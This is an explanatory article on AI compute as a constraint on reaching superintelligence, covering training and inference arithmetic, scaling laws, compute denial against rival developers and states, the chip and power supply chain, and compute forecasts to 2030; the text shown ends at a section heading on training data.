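# AI Compute as a Constraint on Superintelligence and as a Means of Controlling Who Builds It

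## What compute is and when it is the binding constraint

Compute is the processing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence. It comes from specialized chips, which work together by the tens of thousands in data centers, and engineers measure it in arithmetic operations performed or chips available. The most capable AI models have required very large amounts of compute, and only a few companies can produce the chips. Compute has therefore become central to arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. One question is whether compute, rather than data, algorithms or skilled researchers, limits how fast developers progress toward such a system. The other is whether a government or a company could keep others from building superintelligence by restricting their compute.

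### From a chip to a training run

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that combines them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all the computation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the products. An ordinary processor can do relatively few of these steps at once. An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, with fast memory beside them to supply the numbers.

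One addition or multiplication on such a chip is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Analysts measure the size of a computing job in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, reaches about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second at the reduced numerical precision common in training. Newer chips are faster, so analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its total speed.

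Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 100 days. The chips spend part of that time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so they deliver perhaps 40% of their peak speed, a share that engineers call utilization. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, which gives:

100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. At that rate, the run could train a trillion-parameter model on about 58 trillion tokens. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost $480 million. Half as many chips could do the same computation in 200 days, so a developer short of chips can train for longer instead, until the run would take so long that competitors' newer models made it pointless.

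### What developers spend compute on

Training compute is used to make a model, experiment compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run the finished model for users. The quoted cost of "training" a well-known model often covers only the final run, which produces the released version, and can leave out most of the development cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million, roughly 10%, went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, generating artificial training data and basic research. The estimate combines press reports of OpenAI's total spending with Epoch AI's own calculation of what each final run cost, and it covers one company in one year.

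Experiments take a lot of compute because small tests can mislead, and a laboratory can learn whether an idea works at large scale only by testing it there. Epoch AI's review of software progress cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on software ideas that look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. Other ideas become useful only at larger scale. Training a model to reason at length before it answers would probably have been wasted effort on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but became important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

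Compute for the final training run can fall while a developer's total compute rises, so looking only at final runs can give the false impression that the developer needs less compute. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

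Inference takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. At the same utilization, the 100,000 chips in the example could process about 20 million tokens a second with the trillion-parameter model. The real figure would be lower for generating text, which is usually limited by how fast the chips can move data from memory. Inference used to matter mainly as a cost of serving customers. It now affects capability as well, because a reasoning model writes out long chains of intermediate steps and often does better with more of them. Training also uses inference. In reinforcement learning, which follows the initial training on text, the model generates many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts its parameters to favor the successful ones.

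### Scaling laws, pretraining loss and effective compute

Developers risk hundreds of millions of dollars on a single run because they can forecast part of the result, the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 50% yields a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 10% yields 2.30, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over every token in the test text.

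A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of smaller training runs, that relates loss to the resources used in training. A simple version is L = E + A/C^a, where L is the loss, C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and a are fitted constants. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above E, so the gains are predictable but each is smaller than the last. With an illustrative value of 0.05 for a, ten times the compute would cut the loss above E by about 11%, and halving that loss would take about a million times the compute.

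A new algorithm or cleaner data can let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute, which has the same effect as having more compute. Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and finds that its methods of a year earlier would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it. The efficiency gain is a little over 3, and the effective compute, relative to the earlier methods, is 10^26 FLOP. The definition works less well for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an existing capability, but it does not improve the strongest model.

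Loss can miss large differences in capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, though he considers it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly equal losses. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability scale, and the reasoning model o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

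Pretraining progress sped up in 2026, though in January 2025 it was reasonable to suspect that pretraining had run its course. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers were assuming larger pretraining runs would remain the path to better AI just as companies turned to reasoning at inference time. He had a point in the short term. OpenAI's loss figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the same data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven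 times as fast.

### Why nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs

The word "superintelligence" has become ambiguous. It usually means a system, so far hypothetical, that would surpass human intellect in a very wide range of subjects, as Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* (2026) explains. In September 2026, however, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US government use, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. US official documents after that date may therefore use the phrase for any AI.

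A compute requirement in the stricter sense would need two links, from compute to loss and from loss to ability. Scaling laws supply the first, for a given set of methods. The second has so far been known only after the fact. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models on a fixed body of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists them as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Between GPT-3.5 and that later model, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% to about 47%. Nobody could have predicted new mathematics from those two percentages alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked in a comment reproduced by Mowshowitz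 that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but this is his judgment and does not follow from the scaling law.

Better software also reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's influential forecast of human-level AI estimated the compute required by comparison with biological brains, and arrived at a median date of around 2050. According to a critique that Epoch AI relays, that date may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated how quickly software progress would lower the requirement. Any estimate of the FLOP needed for superintelligence would likewise hold only for the methods of a particular year.

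### What makes a constraint binding

An input is the binding constraint on a developer's progress if increasing it by a given proportion, such as 10%, would speed progress more than the same proportional increase in any other input, with the rest held fixed. The comparison uses proportions because chips and researchers have no common unit. If a laboratory's researchers propose fifty worthwhile experiments a month and its chips can run only twenty, compute is the binding constraint, because more chips would shorten the queue of experiments while more researchers would lengthen it. If the laboratory tripled its chips, it could run sixty experiments a month but would have only fifty to run, so the binding constraint would then be the number of worthwhile ideas.

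The definition therefore applies to a particular developer at a particular time, and it concerns the effect of having a little more of an input. An input can be indispensable, as electricity is, without being the one the developer most needs more of. A binding input can also have substitutes.

### Scarcity, the leader's bottleneck and the follower's

Arguments about controlling AI often treat three separate claims as one: that compute is scarce, that more compute would speed up the leader more than any other input would, and that denying compute stops a follower. The leader is the developer with the most capable models, and a follower is anyone trying to match it.

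Chips can be scarce without compute being the binding constraint on the leading AI developer. Developers want more chips than they can get at current prices, and according to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But Epoch AI also estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the companies building the most advanced models. Even in a tight market, a leader with enough money could bid chips away from other users, and might then find that a lack of good training data or good ideas was holding it back.

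Even when chips are scarce and the leader would gain more from extra chips than from anything else, an embargo may only delay a follower. For example, a leader might have 100 units of compute a year and split them as OpenAI did in 2024, with 90 for experiments and other research and 10 for the final training run. An embargo limits the follower to 12 units a year. If the follower learns what worked from publications, departing employees or the leader's product, it can skip most of the research, spend 2 units checking the recipe and 10 on the run, and match the leader's model within a year or so.

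Epoch AI likewise argues that if real developers spend mostly on exploration, a competitor who learns the results can replicate them for a fraction of the cost. A follower may also find efficiencies of its own. Magic, a small developer that says it does not yet have 100,000 chips, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the FLOP, for roughly $500,000. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so Magic could examine the model it was trying to match. The comparison does not cover the leaders' unpublished models or reinforcement learning.

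The example also shows when denial would work. If the leader kept its methods secret, the follower would need seven and a half years to repeat 90 units of research on 12 units a year. If the leader's next model required a final run of 50 units, knowing the recipe would not be enough. A follower limited to one unit a year would need ten years for even the 10-unit run, unless better software reduced the requirement first. So the effect of denial depends on how much it cuts the follower's compute, how much knowledge leaks and how fast the leader's runs grow. It does not depend on whether compute constrains the leader, because even if the leader were short only of ideas, followers could still have too few chips to use those ideas once they spread.

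### Three kinds of follower

Followers differ in what they can buy and in what they are trying to achieve.

A rival company usually draws on the same chip suppliers, cloud providers and pool of researchers as the leader. It can compete even when it is well behind in compute, as Anthropic did in 2025, when it almost certainly had far less than OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. It can also close the gap with money, and Anthropic has since moved to secure more compute, including capacity it rents from SpaceX. To hold such a company back, a government would have to restrict purchases and training inside its own market, for instance through rules on training runs above a certain size.

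Export controls can keep foreign chips from a rival state but not from a domestic company. Unlike any company, though, a state can pay for a chip industry that loses money for years, concentrate the country's chips in one project, and use its intelligence services to obtain the leader's methods or the model itself. It may also want AI throughout its economy and armed forces, which would take inference compute on a national scale. A shortage of that compute could hurt the state even if its best laboratory had matched the leader's best model.

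A small group, whether a start-up, a team of academics or a terrorist cell, cannot pay for a run like the one worked out above. It can wait for the price to fall or use models that others release. Epoch AI found that, on several measures of performance, the best downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less. These may be enough for a group that wants one fixed ability, such as help with making a biological weapon. Building superintelligence first would be much harder for the same group, because it would have no finished example to copy and very little compute for experiments.

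## How much AI compute can be built by 2030

The leader in AI and its followers depend on the same chain of factories, data centers and power plants, and the growth of that chain limits how much compute any of them can have in 2030. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to roughly 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Making one more chip is fairly quick. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a complete chip ships about ten weeks after its processor leaves the factory, and that installing it in a data center takes another few weeks to three months. Expanding production is slow because existing factories are full and new ones take years to build.

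### From wafer to finished chip

Chip factories, called fabs, make processors by printing dozens of copies of a circuit on a wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon. The industry labels successive generations of this process 5-nanometer, 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer, with smaller numbers for denser circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the generations that AI chips use. S&P Global (2026) reported that TSMC's fabs ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) put the company's 3-nanometer output at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month, which was not enough to fill its orders.

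A fab takes two to three years to build, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). Developing a new generation of manufacturing technology, building capacity for it and reaching high volume takes five to seven years in all, TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Most of the advanced wafers that the world can make in 2028 will therefore come from fabs that already exist or are under construction. TSMC's additions include a second Arizona fab, which should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan, which should follow in the first half of 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*). TSMC also expects to double its 2-nanometer output in 2027. In October 2026, Wei said that demand still far exceeded supply and that he could not tell whether the gap would narrow, because customers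 kept raising their orders (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 2026).

Fabs print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Lithography and other advanced equipment takes 12 to 18 months to deliver, and Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years, including installation and fine-tuning. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in the AI economy, estimates that about 700 EUV machines will be in use by 2031, based on the work of chip analyst Dylan Patel. If the machines made only AI chips, they could supply data centers drawing 780 to 870 gigawatts (GW) between 2026 and 2031, or half that if half their capacity went to phones and other products. The machines do not seem to be limiting TSMC's expansion for now. Its chief financial officer said in July 2026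 that the company plans well ahead with its equipment suppliers and foresees no bottleneck.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor to feed it data. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Sales rose from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but further growth means making less ordinary memory. Chiam, Xie and Wang calculate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026) that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and nearly four times as much in the generation that arrived in 2026. Each new AI chip also carries more of it. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra and Rubin chips have 50% more than its Blackwell chips.

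The memory makers, like TSMC, are short of cleanroom space and must build more before they can install more equipment. They also have less reason than before to favor memory for AI, because ordinary memory has become so scarce that its profit margins have caught up with those on existing high-bandwidth contracts. AI chip designers may have to pay more to persuade suppliers to switch. A slump in phone and computer sales would help only a little. Chiam and colleagues expect consumer shipments to fall by 10% to 15%. They estimate that a 25% fall would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's high-bandwidth demand, measured in bits, but high-bandwidth memory needs three times the wafer capacity per bit, so the same production lines could meet only about a quarter of that demand.

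Advanced packaging, the last step, joins processor and memory on a single base. TSMC controls nearly all capacity for CoWoS, the leading version. According to figures Epoch AI compiled from industry reports, that capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, and was expected to reach 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. Capacity nearly doubled in 2025, and expected growth for 2026 was about 40%.

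Accounts differ on whether packaging is still the main bottleneck. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues wrote that the packaging shortage was easing and that 3-nanometer wafers and memory were now the main shortages. In July Wei told investors that TSMC's tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed a rival method from Intel because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC sizes its packaging lines to match its wafer output, so a small unexpected change in either could move the bottleneck. Packaging is the easiest of these steps to outsource, because Intel and specialist firms such as Amkor can do some of it.

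### Where the supply of chips can still grow

In 2025, some inputs to AI chips were much scarcer than others. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and, by value, over 90% of high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. It inferred the number of chips from company revenues and inventories, multiplied by the wafer area, memory and packaging each model needs, and compared the totals with world supply. The chip counts are uncertain because companies do not publish unit sales by chip, but errors of that kind are very unlikely to explain the gap between 90% and 12%.

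AI chip designers could therefore take little more packaging or memory from other buyers, and had to wait for suppliers to add production lines. They could get more wafers, however, by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, who used most of the other 88%. If packaging and memory had kept pace, AI processor output could in principle have grown about eightfold without any new fabs.

AI is already taking much of that reserve. Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI will use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, as every major AI chip moves to that generation. These percentages include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers and exclude the large 5-nanometer lines that Epoch AI counted, so the rise from 12% overstates the change. But the newest chips need the newest lines, where little phone capacity is left to shift to AI. Chiam and colleagues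 estimate that moving a quarter of the phone industry's 3-nanometer wafers to AI in 2026 would yield about 700,000 more Rubin chips. If each Rubin matches about six H100s, that is around 4 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of all the AI compute sold up to the end of 2025. This shift could happen only once, and the extra chips would still need memory and packaging. After 2027, growth in the supply of wafers, memory and packaging will depend mostly on new factories.

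### Buildings, grid connections and power

Finished chips can't be used without a building that has cooling and electricity. More companies control this part of the supply chain, including cloud providers, property developers, utilities and makers of electrical equipment, and local governments can refuse permission to build. Epoch AI estimates that a large data center usually takes one to two years to build, though xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished its first Colossus site in Memphis, which had over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Sites that draw more than a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, take longer. The developer Crusoe planned to reach 1.2 GW at Abilene, Texas, two years after starting construction, and Meta expected its Hyperion site of over 1.5 GW to take four or five years. Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

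Electrical equipment adds further delays. Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026) puts the wait for transformers, which convert high-voltage power for use on site, at more than 160 weeks. It is an investor's memo and weaker evidence than the companies' own figures. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) found in November 2026 that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support and that some will never be built.

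Chips were still probably scarcer than power in 2026. TSMC's management said in January that the big cloud companies had planned their electricity supply five or six years ahead and that wafers were the main bottleneck for AI, according to a summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC could be wrong about its customers' power, but it has money at stake, and Wei said in July that it checks the progress of their data centers, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure that its chips will not sit in storage. Power can still be the tighter limit locally, for example for a company in Virginia that has chips but no grid connection.

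### Why bigger projects take longer

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that these delays would slow the growth of compute even if money remained available. As developers plan bigger projects, they can no longer rely on existing chips and buildings, and each new obstacle takes longer to overcome.

| Developer's investment in compute | Main constraint | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 years |
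| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 0.5 years |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Major upgrade of a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | New leading-edge fab | 4 to 5 years |

Investors who are unsure of the returns will fund a thousandfold increase in compute only in steps. They will pay for perhaps ten times as much, wait to see what the resulting model earns, and then decide on the next tenfold increase. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, which runs from planning a project to releasing its model. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that was growing about 2.2 times a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would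 delay this to about 2035.

The argument's weakest assumption is that investors wait. They could commit earlier if tests of AI models became better predictors of revenue, and builders can apply for permits before the money arrives. A government could also pay for everything at once, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. Epoch AI accepts that the effect might be half as large as its central estimate, and is more certain of the effect's direction than of its size.

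OpenAI's compute growth has not slowed yet. Its data center capacity tripled in 2025, and its compute budget was due to roughly triple in 2026. This does not refute the argument, because the largest developers can still avoid long lead times by renting chips that others have already installed. Anthropic did this when it took over all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Developers can keep growing this way as long as other users hold a large share of the world's chips.

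### Demand for running models

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the number of tokens the world's chips can produce with the number people want. To gauge supply, it estimates how fast Nvidia's two main Blackwell systems, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, could run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion parameters. The speed depends on the length of the request. A chip first processes the whole input, which mainly uses its arithmetic units. It then writes the answer one token at a time, rereading the model and its stored data about the input at every step, which mainly uses its memory connections. Epoch AI modeled both stages and calibrated the result on 111 test runs of a nearly identical model. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, these systems could together produce about 20 billion output tokens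 a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is common when an AI agent works through a large body of code, they could produce only 500 million.

Epoch AI estimated demand from rough proxies. Google processed about 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, most of them probably input. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as engineers at Meta or Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Today's chips could meet that demand if requests were short, but might not if they were long. Growth is the bigger worry for buyers, because demand appears to rise about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples each year, so demand that started at a tenth of capacity would catch up in about two years.

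Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models processing those tokens are, and a smaller, cheaper model can often do work that used to need a larger one. Prices still point to a shortage. Rents for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Chiam and colleagues asked every specialist AI cloud provider they knew for a small cluster, and none had one available. A chip serving customers cannot be used for training or experiments at the same time, so a surge in use can leave less compute for research even as total compute grows.

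### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Published forecasts use different measures, including chips, gigawatts and units of electricity. Gigawatts are the easiest common unit, though they overstate the compute of countries such as China, whose chips perform fewer computations per watt.

The most detailed projection is Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario. Dean assumed that the total area of AI chips produced would grow by a factor of 1.65 each year, limited by packaging and memory, and that computing power per unit of area would grow by a factor of 1.35 each year. The world's stock of AI chips would then reach 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027 and need 62 GW of power.

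Europe 2031 predicts about 370 GW of AI data centers by 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026, with annual growth falling from around 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because of the limited number of EUV machines. It presents this as a cautious revision of the AI 2027 forecast, which it says gave 435 GW by 2030. But that forecast, by Dean, stops at 62 GW at the end of 2027 and doesn't include the 435 GW figure. Reaching 435 GW by the end of 2030 would require capacity to grow about 1.9-fold a year, nearly the pace Dean projected for 2026 and 2027. Dean expected a wafer shortage after 2027 to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year. Extending his table on that assumption, with chips improving at the rates he used, gives about 245 GW at the end of 2030.

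Epoch AI has not published a single forecast in gigawatts for 2030, but its growth rates allow rough estimates. It expected the world's compute to grow two- to threefold in 2026. If compute grew at that pace for two years from 20 million H100-equivalents, it would reach 80 to 180 million at the end of 2027, or roughly 50 to 110 GW at Dean's ratio of power to compute. A chart in Epoch AI's study of token demand continues the recent growth of 3.4 times a year until 2032. At that rate, compute would reach about 9 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. Even if chips kept becoming more efficient, they would need around 3,000 GW, more than twice the generating capacity of the United States. Growth must therefore slow well before 2030, and Epoch AI says elsewhere that the trend cannot last without an economic transformation.

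The IEA's projection is much lower. Under the policies that governments have announced, it expects all data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, equivalent to a constant draw of 114 GW. That is roughly double the 2025 figure, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase. The property firm JLL, whose figures Galileo Research relays, expects total data center capacity to rise from 103 GW to 200 GW by 2030. Together, the two projections imply that data centers use a little over half of their capacity on average, and that AI's share of the 2030 capacity would be very roughly 100 GW.

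| Forecast | End of 2027 | 2030 or 2031 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | 62 GW | About 245 GW in 2030, if extended with his expected slowdown | Packaging and memory limit growth until 2027, wafers afterwards |
| Europe 2031 | | About 370 GW by 2031 | EUV machines slow growth to 1.25-fold a year |
| Epoch AI, growth rates converted | 50 to 110 GW | About 3,000 GW in 2030, which is not feasible | Recent growth continues |
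| IEA, converted | | Roughly 100 GW for AI in 2030 | Announced policies, with delays in grid connections and equipment |

The later forecasts differ by a factor of more than three, only partly because Europe 2031's forecast covers an extra year. Dean and Europe 2031 start from the supply of chips and assume there will be enough power to run them. The IEA starts from electricity and allows more for slow grids. If chips are the tighter limit, as they seemed to be in 2026, the higher numbers deserve more weight for the next two years. By 2030 power could easily become the tighter limit, since 245 GW of AI data centers running at half their capacity would use more electricity than the IEA expects for all data centers.

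Even the starting point is uncertain. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the total power draw of the world's AI chips at over 10 GW, while Europe 2031 starts from about 30 GW. OpenAI reported 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide would need about 22 GW, which is between the two estimates.

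### How earlier forecasts have fared

Dean's forecasts for 2025 were close to later estimates. In April 2025, he expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. Epoch AI later estimated that companies had sold 20 million and had 12 to 16 million running. Dean also expected the leading AI company to spend $16 billion on compute in 2025, the amount press reports later gave for OpenAI.

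He was less accurate about the details. He expected AI to take at most about 40% of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometer capacity by 2027 and considered a wafer shortage very unlikely before 2028, but by early 2026 wafers were among the scarcest inputs. He also expected packaging capacity to double every year. It nearly doubled in 2025 but was not on course to do so in 2026. Spending rose faster than he expected. He forecast $600 billion for AI data centers in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, while Epoch AI estimated that AI capital spending was already close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, though its definition may be somewhat broader.

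The chip industry's own forecasts have mostly been too low. TSMC's yearly investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025, almost three years after the AI boom began, and Chiam and colleagues blame that delay for much of the present shortage. In 2026 the company raised its forecast of revenue growth from over 30% to slightly above 40%, and then to about 44%. Dean's forecasting record suggests that forecasts based on the supply chain work well a year or two ahead, when the relevant factories already exist. Forecasts for 2030 depend much more on investors' future decisions.

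### Debt, share prices and local opposition

AI capital spending of $1 trillion a year is almost 1% of the world's economic output and takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the construction. Epoch AI calculates that once the top developers can no longer take a larger share of existing chips, AI spending would have to more than double every year for them to quadruple their compute annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030.

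The companies have therefore turned to debt. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank of England warned in November that AI financing was becoming more complex and circular, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). In circular financing, a chipmaker might invest in a customer that then buys its chips, so trouble at one company can quickly spread to others. Shares tied to AI also fell that autumn. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

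A fall in share prices affects the supply of compute after a long delay. Fabs that will produce chips in 2027 and early 2028 are already under construction, so a shortage of capital would mainly reduce supply in 2029 and 2030. TSMC's investment for 2027 will be an early sign. In October, before the worst of the sell-off, Goldman Sachs forecast that it would be $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, already discounts his customers' forecasts. He said in July that each customer's chief executive gives him an honest but aggressive estimate, and that "all the truth together is not a truth." If buyers did cut back, the stock of chips would still grow. Even with constant spending, they would add chips every year, and the new chips would be better than the old.

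Opposition to data centers is also rising. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that US voters sided against the industry in nearly all of the local measures on data centers decided on November 3, 2026. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents object to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. When a town refuses a data center, it mostly gets built somewhere else, so these votes are more likely to delay construction than to reduce total capacity by much. State or national restrictions would matter more. Foreign sites could absorb some of the displaced projects, though Europe 2031 counts only about 24 GW of announced gigawatt-scale projects across the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil.

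### How the frontier developers share the supply

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies like these. This concentration makes chips easier to track, because a government that wanted to know who was using large amounts of compute could start with a few owners.

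Epoch AI estimates use separately from ownership, and is much surer of some developers than of others.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | The company's own figure of 1.9 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 1 to 2.5 million | A guess at its share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo that credits it with 1.4 GW, and known sites |
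| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably fewer than OpenAI | Meta owned about 2.3 million, many of them used to rank posts and ads |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Its Colossus sites |

OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the compute in operation, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. All five together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and uses such as recommendation systems, image generation and biology. The estimate for DeepMind has a wide range because Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products, so Epoch AI can say only that OpenAI may have had a narrow lead.

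OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is growing faster than the world's total AI compute. Outside forecasts put each company at 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together hold 20% of the world's compute and expand a third faster than the world total. At that rate, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five, but before then they would run out of chips to take from others, and their growth would slow to that of the whole supply chain. Dean expected less concentration, with the leading company holding 15% to 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2027.

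It is harder to establish how a developer divides its own compute. Dean guessed that OpenAI in 2024 used about 40% for training runs, 20% for producing artificial training data, 4% for research experiments, 33% for serving customers and the rest for other purposes. Epoch AI later calculated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which suggests that Dean's figure for experiments was too low. The comparison is inexact because Dean's training runs include large ones that never led to a release.

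Dean's best guess was that in late 2027 experiments would rise to 35% of a developer's compute and the share used to serve customers would fall to 13%, as AI systems took over more of the research and needed compute to test their ideas. Giving customers a smaller share would be expensive for the developer, because their payments fund the next round of chips. Anthropic added $6 billion of annualized revenue in February 2026 alone, and Chiam and colleagues believe it would have added more if it had had the compute to serve more customers.

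## Training data and skilled researchers as rival constraints

A developer with all the chips it wanted would still need training data and skilled researchers. A shortage of either could hold back progress more than a shortage of compute.

### The stock of public text

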